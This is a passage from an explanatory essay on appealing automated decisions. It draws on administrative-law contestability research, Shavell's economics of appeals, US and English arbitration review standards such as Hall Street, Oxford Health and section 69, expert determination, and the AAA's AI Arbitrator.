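# Appeals from automated decisions and the role of expert reviewers

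## What an appeal from an automated decision is

An appeal from an automated decision is a request to review, and possibly change, a decision that a computer system has made about someone. For example, a tax office's software might check a return, strike out a deduction and issue a bill without any official reading the return. If the taxpayer doesn't object within a month, the bill becomes final, even if the deduction was proper.

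"Automated" means that the decision takes effect without a person having weighed the individual case. In the tax office's design, the machine's decision is final unless someone challenges it within the time allowed. Institutions may call the challenge an objection, a complaint or a reconsideration, but it is an appeal if it asks someone to reopen a decision already made. Similar designs exist in welfare, health insurance, platform work and content moderation. Arbitration, in which a private decision-maker settles a dispute, is stricter, because the losing side generally cannot appeal and a court will cancel the award only on narrow grounds.

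### Review afterwards and approval beforehand

People use "human review" for two different arrangements. In one, the software only makes recommendations, and an official approves each one before it takes effect. In an appeal system, the software makes the decisions, and a person reviews only the cases where someone objects. Prior approval covers everyone, including people who would never have complained, without their having to do anything. An appeal happens only if the affected person starts it, and by then the decision is in force or soon will be.

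Institutions choose appeals because of volume, cost and speed. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month (the numbers are invented). Approving each one beforehand, at ten minutes a case, takes about 1,670 hours of staff time, or ten full-time people. If 2% of those affected appeal and each appeal takes two hours, the agency spends 400 hours, and the other 98% of decisions go out the same day. Some of that saving is work moved to the public, who now have to notice the mistake, understand it and write the letter.

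Approval beforehand may also be less effective than intended because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. If an official signs 300 outputs a day without reading them, the decisions are still automated, because the official has not weighed any of the cases.

### The parts of an appeal

Administrative law, the body of rules by which people challenge government decisions, had to work out how to do this long before anyone automated anything. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, took the main features of the Australian system and turned each into a question for people who build algorithmic ones. Their list covers who may appeal, notice, reasons, the kinds and limits of review, and remedies. With deadlines, interim effect and feedback added, an appeal design has eight parts:

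1. Trigger and deadline. Someone must have the right to appeal, against a decision of a kind that allows it, within a set time.
2. Notice and reasons. The person has to learn that there is a decision, that software made it, why it came out as it did and how to challenge it.
3. Record. This is the evidence, reasons and system information that the reviewer and the appellant can see. The two of them may not see the same things.
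4. Reviewer. In internal review, the body that made the decision looks at it again. In external review a separate body does, such as a tribunal or an independent reviewer.
5. Standard of review. This rule says how wrong a decision must be before the reviewer may change it. In fresh review (lawyers say *de novo*) the reviewer decides the case anew and gives the first decision no weight, while in deferential review the first decision stands unless it has a defect of a listed or serious kind.
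6. Effect while pending. If the institution must hold off carrying out the decision until the appeal is over, the appeal has suspensive effect.
7. Remedy. Some reviewers can put a new decision in place of the old one, and others can only send the case back. Compensation for harm in the meantime is a separate matter.
8. Feedback. The result may reach the people who maintain the system, or it may go no further than the one case.

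A weakness in one part of an appeal can make the other parts ineffective. Lyons and colleagues describe two kinds of review in Australia. In a merits review, the reviewer considers facts, law and policy and can make a new decision. In a judicial review, the court considers only whether the process was lawful, and at most it can order the original decision-maker to decide again. Someone who complains only that the decision was wrong needs a merits review, because she may lose a judicial review even if she is right.

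The record causes the most trouble when software makes the decision. The Houston school district used a statistical method called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress, and it ended some teachers' contracts based on their scores. The private company behind EVAAS kept the source code and methodology secret as its own property. Twelve teachers and their union sued and successfully argued that they could not meaningfully challenge a score without seeing how the company had calculated it.

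Even when a system is open, a reviewer may be unable to examine the decision under appeal. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) insist that a system be able to reproduce a given decision when it is challenged, producing the same output from the same inputs. Their recommendations, *Challenging the Machine*, followed a workshop on automated decisions by American government bodies. Reproducing a decision takes version control and careful records. If an agency decides a case in March and updates its model before the appeal in June, the reviewer may be testing a different version from the one that decided the case.

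An appeal requires more than reasons for the decision. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an explanation, which helps a person understand an outcome, from contestation, which lets her dispute it and perhaps get another. Computer scientists also use the term "recourse" for a list of changes the person could make to change the model's answer, such as paying down a debt before applying for the loan again. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites an objection by Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano that such advice assumes the decision was correct. If someone was refused a loan because the lender had a stranger's debts on file, she needs the lender to correct the file.

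### Three kinds of expertise

A reviewer can be an expert in the subject of the decision, in the law that governs it, or in how the system works. Few people are expert in all three, so asking for "an expert" does not make clear what the reviewer should know.

If a Houston teacher appealed a low score, different experts could review different questions. An experienced head teacher, who is a subject-matter expert, could observe lessons and judge the quality of the teaching. A lawyer could say whether the district may dismiss someone for a low score and by the procedure it used. A statistician who knows the model could check whether it had matched the right pupils to the teacher and how much the score could have varied by chance. The statistician would not know how to judge a lesson, but could catch a matching error that the head teacher would probably never think of.

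Landau and colleagues list the ways in which such systems go wrong, and these errors call for different kinds of reviewer. Developers may have trained the system on bad data, which takes a technical reviewer to find. The software may misstate the law or the programme's rules, which a lawyer can catch. The facts about the individual may be false or incomplete. In that case the appellant is often the best-informed person, and the reviewer only needs to be willing to believe a document over a database. Finally, some tools get a certain percentage of cases wrong even when everyone has done everything properly. No expert will find a defect in those cases, so only a reviewer who has the power to decide afresh and knows the subject well enough to do so can correct the result.

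The same recommendations call for legal and policy managers to work with AI specialists throughout a system's life, joined by people from fields such as health care when the system affects those fields. This advice is for building and maintaining a system. An appeal body would struggle to assemble such a group for one person's case, so most designs have to choose which of these experts to include.

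### The economic argument for appeals

The economist Steven Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains why an institution might rely on appeals instead of spending the money on better first decisions. People who lose often know whether the decision was a mistake. A taxpayer, for example, knows whether she really paid an expense. If only the people with wrong decisions appeal, the appeal body reviews only those decisions, and society gets its errors corrected without paying for extra care in every case.

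The exact condition is short. In his answer to a critic, Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, writes *R*c for what a person can expect to gain from appealing a wrong decision, *R*n for what she can expect from appealing a correct one, and *c* for what the appeal costs her. Appeals sort the errors from the rest when

*R*c > *c* > *R*n.

For example, suppose a tax bill is for $1,000, and the reviewer cancels 80% of wrong bills and 5% of correct ones. An appeal is then worth $800 on average to someone with a wrong bill and $50 to someone with a correct one. If appealing costs $200 in time and trouble, only the person with the wrong bill appeals. If it costs $20, both appeal, but the institution can deter the person with the correct bill by charging a $100 fee. If it costs $900, neither appeals, but a $400 subsidy would make an appeal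 worthwhile for the person with the wrong bill.

This is elegant, and it leans on three assumptions.

People must be able to tell when the decision is wrong. The taxpayer can, but a job applicant who gets a low score from a hiring model mostly can't, since she has never seen the model or the other applicants. Shavell knew that litigants have imperfect information and treated this as a complication of his model of appeals, but for opaque software it is closer to the normal case.

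The cost of appealing must also fall between the values of the two appeals for everybody. If the tax bill is only $100, an appeal is worth $80 to the person whose bill is wrong and $5 to the person whose bill is right. At a cost of $200, the person with the wrong bill won't appeal, however sure she is. A system that makes a very large number of small mistakes could therefore run for years without people appealing them.

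Reviewers must also reverse wrong decisions more often than correct ones. A reviewer who mostly defers to the software's output lowers *R*c towards *R*n, and the reason to appeal disappears as the gap between them closes.

Edward Schwartz, in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1995), argued that this mechanism would fail. If only wronged people appeal, a rational judge who sees an appeal should conclude that the appellant was wronged, and reverse. Once judges reverse everything, people with correct decisions will appeal too. Only a difference in cost could then keep the two groups apart, and Schwartz saw little reason why a bad appeal should cost much more to bring than a good one. Shavell replied that judges decide on what happened at trial and don't draw this inference. The teachers of civil procedure he consulted agreed that it would be unseemly, and perhaps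 reversible error, for a judge to cite the mere fact of an appeal as a reason. That seems a fair answer for courts, but it is weaker for a claims handler, who writes no opinion and may draw any inference, including the opposite one, that people who appeal are just trying their luck.

The economic case for appeals rests on incentives as well as error correction. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models how the threat of appeal disciplines the first decision-maker. Let *d** be the correct award and *c* the cost of an appeal. A party will appeal only if the decision misses *d** by more than *c* in the direction that hurts her. A decision-maker who wants to avoid appeals therefore stays between *d** − *c* and *d** + *c*, and in the simplest version of the model nobody needs to appeal. Lowering the cost of an appeal narrows this range. Random checks could also discipline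 the decision-maker, but somebody has to carry them out and pay for them, whereas the threat of appeal costs nothing in the basic model.

Appeals work differently in two ways when software makes a decision about a single person. First, only one side can appeal. Shavell's example is a claimant for Social Security benefits, who will never complain of getting too much, so errors in her favour go unreviewed. The threat of an appeal still limits how little the agency can pay her, but only loosely. If the right benefit is $1,000 and an appeal costs $200, the agency can pay $800 without facing an appeal. Second, the prospect of being overruled has no effect on software. It can only influence the people who configure the software, and only if they are told about reversals and face consequences for them. Random checks therefore seem more useful here than in the basic model, since they can catch errors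 that nobody complains about.

### What a reversal rate can and cannot tell

Institutions that publish anything about appeals tend to publish two numbers. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, and the reversal rate is the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer changes the decision in the appellant's favour. Both are easy to misread, as another invented example shows.

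A system makes 10,000 adverse decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong. If 10% of the people with wrong decisions appeal, and 1% of those with right ones do, reviewers receive 100 appeals against wrong decisions and 90 against right ones. If they reverse 80% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, they reverse 84 or 85 of the 190 decisions appealed, or about 44%.

Nearly half of the appeals here succeeded, but the system got 10% of all its decisions wrong, because the people who appeal are not a representative sample. The low appeal rate also doesn't show that everyone else was content. Fewer than 2% of people appealed, and 900 of those who didn't had received wrong decisions. Another 20 people with wrong decisions appealed and lost, so appeals corrected 8% of the errors.

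The sorting that Shavell described is working rather well in this example. People with wrong decisions are ten times as likely to appeal, and more than half of all appeals concern real errors, against a tenth of decisions overall. There are just far too few appeals. The share of errors that the process corrects is the appeal rate among wronged people multiplied by the reviewers' success with their cases, 10% times 80%. The reversal rate depends instead on the mix of cases that arrive, and very different systems can produce the same mix:

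| Invented system | Wrong decisions out of 10,000 | Appeals against wrong decisions | Appeals against right decisions | Reversal rate | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 44% | 8% |
| Everyone appeals ten times as often | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 44% | 80% |
| A tenth as many errors, and fewer appeals from people with right decisions | 100 | 10 | 9 | 44% | 8% |

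A low reversal rate is not necessarily good news either. If the reviewers in the first system became more deferential and reversed only 20% of the wrong decisions they reviewed, the reversal rate would drop to about 13% even if the software stayed the same. The reversal rate therefore measures neither the error rate nor the protection people get. To learn the error rate, someone has to re-decide a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody appealed.

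A low rate of challenges also does not show that a system works well, because on the figures above it is compatible with 1,000 errors. Landau and colleagues sensibly advise agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may point to flaws that call for redesigning the system or even switching it off.

### The right to contest and what people expect of it

In *The Right to Contest AI*, the law professors Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest automated decisions, modeled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. American proposals for regulating AI had largely overlooked such a right and relied on rules for the system as a whole, such as impact assessments and audits, which the right would supplement. Kaminski and Urban study four existing schemes: the right to contest in Article 22 of the GDPR, the European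 Union's data protection law; the American procedure for taking down and restoring material after a copyright complaint; the American rules on disputed credit card charges; and the European right to have search engines remove certain links about oneself. Private companies handle challenges under all four, often quickly and in bulk, so the large number of automated decisions does not by itself rule out a right to contest them.

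The phrase "in addition" is important because appeals help only some people. In the first invented system, the right to appeal matters a great deal to the 80 people for whom reviewers reverse a wrong decision, but only an audit could help the other 920.

Organisations that may have to run such appeals also see their limits. In 2019 the Australian government asked for comments on voluntary ethical principles for AI, one of which was contestability, the ability to challenge what an algorithm has done. Lyons and colleagues read the 116 published submissions, from companies, universities, public bodies, associations and individuals, and analysed the 65 that dealt with appeals or redress. Respondents disagreed about whether contestability is a principle in its own right or a tool for fairness, accountability or autonomy. They largely agreed that it exists to protect individuals against a more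 powerful decision-maker, and many wanted it in legislation, with real remedies. Several added that it puts the burden on the person least able to carry it. Lyons and colleagues conclude that contestation should be the last line of defence, and they cite a warning from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that governments have used existing appeals processes to justify refusing reform. Most of the submissions came from academia and business, so the people whom automated decisions harm most were poorly represented.

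The submissions mostly proposed using the existing process for appealing human decisions, in which a person complains to the body that made the decision, then goes to an ombudsman, tribunal or court, and a human reviews the case. Few asked whether that process suits decisions made by software. Lyons and colleagues leave several policy questions to whoever sets up the process, including whether the reviewer checks only the input data or also how the algorithm works. If she decides the case anew, they also leave open whether she follows the algorithm's rules or others, and whether she may rely on the same information the algorithm did. The National Australia Bank, one of the few doubters, worried that a human who remakes a contested decision would introduce bias and might not reach the same result twice.

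*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that people want some control over the process to improve their chances of a favourable outcome, and that a human seems easier to sway than a second algorithm. Their preference for a human reviewer may have little to do with accuracy. In the paper's online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for a human.

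## How courts review arbitration awards

Instead of suing each other, the parties to an arbitration agree to let a person of their choice, or a panel of three, hear both sides and decide. The agreement is usually a clause in a contract they signed long before the dispute arose. If the loser ignores the decision, called the award, the winner can ask a court to enforce it.

Businesses like arbitration because it is private, is often quicker than a lawsuit and lets them choose an arbitrator who knows the trade. A judge hearing a case about cracked foundations may know nothing about concrete, but a builder and a property owner can appoint an engineer or a construction lawyer. In return, both sides give up most of their right to appeal. A court will check that they got the kind of proceeding they agreed to, but generally won't check whether the arbitrator was right.

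Courts have spent a century working out when an arbitration award should stand even though the reviewing judge thinks it is wrong. Unlike an automated system, an arbitrator weighs the individual case. An institution that wants its software's decisions to be equally hard to overturn would need reasons as good as the ones courts have for deferring to arbitrators.

### The American grounds for overturning an award

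In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires a court to confirm an award unless the losing side proves one of a short list of defects. Section 10 of the Act allows a court to set an award aside, or vacate it, if:

- someone obtained it by corruption, fraud or other undue means;
- an arbitrator was corrupt or evidently partial;
- the arbitrators misbehaved in a way that harmed a party's rights, for instance by refusing to hear evidence that mattered or to postpone the hearing when there was good cause;
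- the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they made no final and definite award.

A mistake about the facts or the law is not a ground for overturning an award. The losing side has three months to challenge the award. If it wins, the court doesn't decide the dispute itself. It may send the case back to the arbitrators if the time the parties allowed for an award hasn't run out.

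Section 11 lets a court correct an award instead of cancelling it. The court can fix an "evident material miscalculation of figures", a similar mistake in describing a person or thing, a ruling on something that nobody had submitted to the arbitrators, or a defect of form.

Some federal appeals courts treat a mistake as "evident" only if it can be seen in the award itself. In *Mid Atlantic Capital v. Bien* (2020), two investors had brought a claim against a brokerage firm, and their expert offered the panel two alternative measures of their loss. The panel awarded both, $292,411 and $484,683. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Mid Atlantic Capital Corporation v. Bien*, the trial court agreed that this paid the investors twice but left the award unchanged because nobody could spot the mistake without looking beyond the award. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that ruling.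 The law firm Burr & Forman, in *Face of the Award Limits Modification of Arbitrators' Miscalculation*, counts three other federal appeals courts that apply the same limit and two that let judges look at the record of the hearing.

Under the majority rule, a court can correct an arbitrator's arithmetic if the award shows her calculations. An odd side effect is that the court may have no visible error to correct if the award states only the total.

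Some parties have tried to expand their right of appeal by contract. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord wanted the toy company Mattel to pay for cleaning up a factory site in Oregon, where tests had found an industrial chemical in the well water. During the lawsuit, the two sides agreed to send this question to an arbitrator. Their agreement required the judge to overturn the award if the arbitrator's legal conclusions were wrong or if substantial evidence did not support his findings of fact. The judge approved the agreement.

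The lease made the tenant, Mattel, responsible for breaches of environmental law. The arbitrator decided for Mattel because he thought Oregon's drinking water statute protected human health and so wasn't an environmental law. The judge ruled that this was a legal error and sent the case back, and the arbitrator then decided for the landlord. Mattel argued that the judge should not have reviewed the legal question, regardless of what the agreement said.

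The Supreme Court agreed with Mattel, by six votes to three, that parties cannot add to the grounds in sections 10 and 11. Justice Souter pointed out that the listed grounds concern extreme conduct such as fraud, unlike a simple mistake of law. The Act also states that a court "must grant" confirmation unless one of the grounds applies, which suggests that parties may not change this rule by agreement. He added that if courts offered full appeals, arbitration would become just a step before a slower court case. Justice Stevens, dissenting, saw no reason to refuse to enforce a reasonable clause that both sides had negotiated fairly, especially when he thought the error was rather glaring.

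The landlord's side predicted that businesses would abandon arbitration if they couldn't get wider review, while one of Mattel's supporters predicted that they would abandon the courts if wider review were allowed. Souter admitted that the majority didn't know who was right. The decision left open whether state law might offer wider review.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Oxford Health Plans LLC v. Sutter* (2013) shows how much error courts tolerate under the section 10 grounds. John Sutter, a paediatrician in New Jersey, claimed that a health insurer had underpaid him and other doctors. His contract barred any "civil action" over a dispute and sent "all such disputes" to arbitration. The arbitrator reasoned that a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of many, is a kind of civil action, so the clause must have sent class actions to arbitration too. The insurer objected that the clause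 sent only "disputes" to arbitration and didn't mention class proceedings.

All nine justices let the arbitrator's reading stand, without endorsing it. Justice Kagan wrote that the only question for a court was whether Sutter's arbitrator had interpreted the contract, even arguably, and he plainly had. He may have interpreted it badly, but "the potential for those mistakes is the price of agreeing to arbitration." Three years earlier, in *Stolt-Nielsen*, the Court had overturned an award for class arbitration, but there the parties had told the arbitrators that they had no agreement on the point. Those arbitrators had nothing to interpret and had simply imposed the policy they preferred.

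American courts therefore defer more to arbitrators than to trial judges. In a later case, the Tenth Circuit explained that it gives no deference to a trial judge's legal conclusions but "maximum deference" to an arbitration panel's decisions.

### Appeals on points of law in England

English judges will look further into an award than American judges if the parties let them. The *Arbitration Act 1996* gives the losing side three routes to court. Under section 67, it can argue that the arbitrators had no authority over the dispute, for example because it never agreed to arbitrate. Section 68 covers serious procedural irregularities that caused substantial injustice, and roughly corresponds to section 10 of the American Act. Section 69 allows an appeal on the ground that the arbitrators got the law wrong, which the American Act does not.

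The appellant first needs a judge's permission, unless the other side consents. The parties must have put the legal question to the arbitrators, and the answer must substantially affect the rights of at least one party. The judge accepts the facts as the arbitrators found them and asks whether their answer to the legal question is obviously wrong. If the question is of general public importance, the answer need only be open to serious doubt. The judge must also think it just and proper for a court to step in despite the agreement to arbitrate. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Arbitration appeals under section 69 of the Arbitration Act 1996* that the test is easier at the appeal itself, where the appellant only has to show that the arbitrators were wrong.

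English parties can agree to exclude these appeals, and most of the standard rules published by arbitration institutions already exclude them. The Act also treats an agreement that the arbitrators need not give reasons as an exclusion, because a judge could hardly find a legal error in an award that states only a figure. In the United States, parties cannot add legal review by agreement.

The *Arbitration Act 2025* left section 69 unchanged but amended section 67. The law firm Clifford Chance writes in *Reforms to English Arbitration Act 1996 to enter into force* (2025) that a challenge to the arbitrators' authority used to mean a full rehearing, even if the arbitrators had already heard the same arguments. The new Act provides for court rules that generally prevent the court from rehearing old evidence and the challenger from raising new evidence or arguments that she could have found in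 time. These limits apply only to someone who took part in the arbitration, so a person who stayed away because she had never agreed to it can still have the court consider all the evidence and arguments.

American law is similar on this point. According to a footnote in *Oxford Health*, courts normally decide whether the parties had a valid arbitration agreement without deferring to the arbitrator, unless the parties clearly gave the arbitrator that question too. In both countries, judges defer only once they are satisfied that the parties agreed to arbitrate.

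Few English challenges succeed, and they are slow. *The Commercial Court Report 2024–2025* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026) records that the court received 73 applications under section 69 in the court year to September 2025. By October, judges had granted permission to appeal in 18 and refused it in 21. They had decided only two of the appeals, and both had failed. A ruling on permission alone took 118 days on average.

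The success rate of challenges, which the report calls low, depends on whether undecided cases are counted. Of the 39 challenges for serious irregularity in the previous year, eight succeeded at least in part, or about a fifth. But judges had decided only 15 of the 39, so more than half of the decided challenges succeeded at least in part. The rest had settled, stalled, moved to another court or fallen away, or were still pending. Three of the 13 decided challenges to the arbitrators' authority succeeded.

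### Expert determination and manifest error

Sometimes the parties don't need a hearing, because they disagree only about a number. They might ask an accountant to value a company or a laboratory to test a cargo, and agree to accept the answer. Lawyers call this expert determination. It resembles a technical machine output more than arbitration does, because the expert applies a method to inputs and reports a result.

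The law firm Haynes Boone notes in *You do the maths* that England has no statute for expert determination comparable to the Arbitration Acts, so judges have developed the rules. The parties are generally bound by the result even if the expert made a mistake. They can escape it if there was fraud or bias, or if the expert departed materially from the instructions.

*Veba Oil Supply and Trading Gmbh v Petrotrade Inc*, decided in 2001, shows the difference between a mistake and a departure from instructions. An expert tested a cargo of oil by a more accurate method than the one in the contract, but the Court of Appeal held that the parties were entitled to the test they had specified. If two companies agreed to accept the output of version 3 of a program, a result from version 4 would presumably be invalid for the same reason, even if version 4 were better.

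Parties who don't want to be bound by every mistake can add an exception for "manifest error". In *AIC Ltd v Its Testing Services (UK) Ltd*, the buyer and seller of a cargo of gasoline had agreed to accept the inspector's results "save for fraud or manifest error". The Court of Appeal in *Veba* defined a manifest error as an oversight or blunder so obvious, and so obviously capable of changing the result, that there is no room for disagreement about it.

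A recent case about West Ham, the football club, shows how narrow this review is. The club's parent company had agreed to pay E20, the public body that holds the main lease of the London Stadium, if the company's shareholders sold shares at a high enough price. The shareholders then sold 187 shares for about £25.8 million and, for another £18 million, gave the buyer an option on 1,022 more. The two sides disagreed about whether the £18 million counted. Solicitors Journal, in *WH Holding Limited v London Stadium LLP*, reports that the expert, a senior barrister, decided that it did and put the payment at £6,132,541.65, £3.6 million more than the company had paid.

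The High Court found manifest error. Lowery's *WH Holding Ltd v E20 Stadium LLP* (2025) explains that the judge thought the expert had patently not followed the contract's formula, which was complex but relatively clear, and that the correct calculation would have reversed the outcome. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal unanimously disagreed and restored the expert's figure, according to *VAR*, an account of the ruling by the law firm CMS. Fenwick Elliott's *WH Holding Ltd v London Stadium LLP (Formerly E20 Stadium LLP)* quotes Lord Justice Phillips's explanation that a party who agrees to an expert's decision normally takes the risk of the expert's mistakes. The £3.6 million error, which the High Court judge had thought too plain for argument, was therefore not manifest enough to overturn the decision. Mistakes about the meaning of a contract are hard to prove manifest because someone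 can nearly always defend the other reading.

### Appeal to a second panel

After *Hall Street*, American parties who want an appeal on the merits can still arrange a private one. Since 2013, the American Arbitration Association, which administers arbitrations, has offered appellate rules that apply only if both sides agree to them. A new panel, normally of three, can overturn an award for a material and prejudicial error of law or a clearly erroneous finding of fact. These grounds are far wider than those in section 10. The panel usually works from written arguments. It can adopt the first award or replace it with its own, but it can't order a new hearing. The first award is not final while the appeal is pending.

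The AAA expects the process to take about three months. It charged $6,000 to file when the rules came out, and the parties must also pay the panel's fees. These costs are small in a dispute over a power station but too high for most disputes between ordinary people and institutions.

### One misread invoice under each rule

Suppose a builder claims the cost of some steel and submits an invoice for $18,400. The decision-maker misreads the 8 as a 3 and allows $13,400, leaving the builder $5,000 short. What happens next depends almost entirely on the standard of review:

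| Standard of review | What the builder gets | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh review | $5,000 | The reviewer reads the invoice again |
| AAA appellate rules | $5,000, but at a loss | The finding is clearly erroneous, but filing costs $6,000 |
| Expert determination with a manifest error exception | $5,000 | Nobody could defend the figure |
| English appeal under section 69 | Nothing | The mistake is about a fact |
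| Section 10 of the American Act | Nothing | The arbitrator was honest, heard the evidence and stayed within his powers |
| Section 11 of the American Act | Possibly $5,000 | It depends on whether the mistake is visible in the award, or whether the court will look beyond it |

In practice, the builder would first ask the arbitrator to correct the slip, which English law and most arbitration rules allow within a short time. The arbitrator can look at the invoice again and see the 8, whereas software that misread a scan might well misread it again.

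A small change in the facts could also change the result under the manifest error exception. If a coffee stain obscured the figure on the invoice, or a later credit note for $5,000 might apply to the same steel, two honest people could disagree about the total, and the lower figure would stand. Under fresh review, the builder could still contest that figure.

Section 10 also removes the economic reason for appealing that Shavell described. A builder with a wrong award has hardly any better chance of overturning it than one with a correct award, because the court doesn't review whether the award was correct. The people who gain from a challenge are those whose arbitrator was biased or refused to listen.

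### Whether the same reasons apply to machines

Judges let wrong awards stand because the parties agreed to the process, chose an impartial decision-maker, got a hearing and often received reasons for the decision. When an agency's or insurer's software rejects a claim, the claimant may have had none of these.

Consent is most clearly missing when the decision-maker is a public body. Taxpayers, for example, do not agree to be assessed by a tax office's software. Insurers and employers have contracts with the people affected, but someone who buys a health policy has not clearly agreed to let a program make the final decision on her claims. Justice Alito raised a similar worry in *Oxford Health*. The other New Jersey doctors had signed arbitration clauses much like Sutter's, but they had never asked this arbitrator to decide whether class proceedings were allowed. Alito thought it far from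 clear that the arbitrator's mistaken answer could bind them.

American courts already enforce arbitration with very thin consent. In *Forced Robot Arbitration*, the law professor David Horton (2024) cites a finding that 81% of the hundred largest American firms had arbitration clauses in their consumer contracts, and an estimate that such clauses cover 60 million non-union workers. Customers and employees rarely negotiate these clauses, and critics say that arbitrators favour the companies that pay their fees and bring them repeat business. An insurer might point to this body of law in reply, but it is a poor argument for extending the arrangement, since thin consent is what opponents of forced arbitration object to.

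An agreement to let software decide a dispute may also be legally unenforceable. Horton argues that the federal Act does not require courts to enforce one, because in 1925 "arbitration" meant a decision by a person. Each state could then make its own rules. The question is still open, and even the AAA's new "AI Arbitrator", which drafts awards in small construction cases, leaves the final decision to a human (Bloomberg Government, *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026).

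Impartiality is a worse problem than consent. A court would set aside an award if the arbitrator worked for one side, and the English Act of 2025 requires arbitrators to disclose anything that might reasonably raise doubts about their impartiality. An insurer's claims software belongs to one side, even if some people find it reassuring that it has no feelings about the claimant. The insurer chose the software, set its thresholds and pays whatever it approves.

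An arbitrator has already heard both parties, so a full appeal would repeat work they have paid for. Software accepts only the inputs its designers provided for, so a claimant with an unusual illness, or a letter explaining a gap in her records, may have no way to submit that information. If she appeals, the reviewer is the first person to consider what she has to say. A reviewer who defers to the software's output may therefore leave her without a hearing.

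Arbitration sets a low standard for giving reasons. Horton points out that many awards are unwritten or unexplained. A well-designed program could do better by recording its inputs, the rule it applied and the version that was running. An institution could supply this justification more easily than the other three.

The analogy holds in some cases. Two companies might agree that a particular meter will measure the gas flowing between them and that its reading will fix the price. They chose the meter together, neither controls it, and both would rather have a quick answer than a perfect one. A court has good reason to treat the reading like the laboratory's report on the gasoline and to correct only an error that nobody could defend.

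Institutions that impose decisions can still make a reasonable case for narrow review. People need to know when a matter is closed, and a business can't plan around a tax bill that stays open to change for years. Software also treats identical inputs alike, whereas human reviewers deciding the same case afresh may disagree. Fresh review also takes more of a reviewer's time than a check for listed defects.

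Cost is a weaker reason to limit review of automated decisions than to limit review of arbitration awards. In arbitration, most of the money has been spent by the time anyone appeals. An institution that automates its decisions saves that money and can spend some of it on proper appeals. Finality mostly requires a deadline for appeals, so a reviewer can still overturn a wrong decision that someone challenged in time.

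Consistency is the most serious of these arguments, but it also means that errors repeat. When Sutter's arbitrator misread a clause, the error affected only that dispute, and another arbitrator could read the same words differently. Suppose instead that a benefits agency's rule counts "regular payments" as income, and a programmer decides that this includes a monthly gift from a grandmother. The reading is arguable, so it would survive the test in *Oxford Health*, and it is not a manifest error either. If reviewers applied those standards, every claimant who received such gifts would lose, even on appeal. The programmer's reading would in effect become law, although no legislature had voted for it and no judge had decided whether it was right.

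## Arbitration awards drafted by AI

Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) has offered a service called the AI Arbitrator, in which software analyses a construction dispute and drafts the award. A human arbitrator revises and issues every award, so human review happens before the decision takes effect and does not depend on an appeal. An issued award is about as hard to overturn as any other arbitration award, so the arbitrator's review is normally the only check on whether the software was right.

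### How the AAA's AI arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers an AI arbitrator for construction cases with two parties and no live witnesses, which can be decided on documents alone. Both sides must opt in, and if either refuses, the case goes to an ordinary AAA arbitration. The AAA announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) that it had trained the software on its past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

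The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the web page for the service, describes how a case proceeds:

1. Each side files its arguments, its evidence and the legal authorities it relies on.
2. The software summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and each side confirms or corrects the summaries.
3. The software writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline, both sides' positions and the key issues. The parties can comment on it for the arbitrator to read.
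4. The software summarises the key issues again for the arbitrator, who edits the summaries. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
5. The software drafts an award.
6. The arbitrator revises the draft as needed and issues the award.

If the software misreads an $18,400 invoice as $13,400, the builder can catch the mistake in step 2. But the parties never see the software's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so only the arbitrator can notice if the software misreads a clause of the contract in step 4.

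The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* promises an experienced arbitrator with special training in reviewing the software's analyses. At least on paper, this arbitrator is well placed to notice problems in them, because she combines knowledge of arbitration with some knowledge of the tool, which few reviewers of automated decisions do.

The AAA claims large savings, but its figures are hard to use. In October 2025, before the service opened, it reported from "early testing" that cases finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Its web page now lists a cost saving of 35–45%. The AAA also told Bloomberg Government that a case could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50%, about twice the 20–25% from early testing. The web page gives neither a fee nor a number of completed cases, so a company can't use it to estimate its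 savings.

The AAA's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, has said that the AAA received a great many requests to use the tool. At launch the AAA planned to extend it to other industries and higher-value claims, and it expects to cover consumer and employment disputes eventually. In May 2026 the service still took only the original kind of construction case. The AAA has since added a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same software to give a party, before it files anything, a non-binding indication of how an arbitrator might analyse the dispute.

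Arbitrators may sign whatever the software drafts. *The AI Arbitrator*, a May 2026 blog post from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), responds that they will be extra vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may well be true of the first cases, but it is a poor reason to expect vigilance in the five-hundredth, when automation bias would have had time to set in. The parties can't check whether the arbitrator simply signed the draft, because they never see it. The AAA could settle much of the question by publishing how often its arbitrators change the outcome the software proposed.

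### The Quebec award with invented authorities

The AAA's users know that software is working on their case, but the parties to a Quebec arbitration learned only afterwards that their arbitrator had used AI. The Quebec Superior Court's decision of 22 April 2026 in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* appears to be the first judgment anywhere to cancel an award because of an arbitrator's use of AI.

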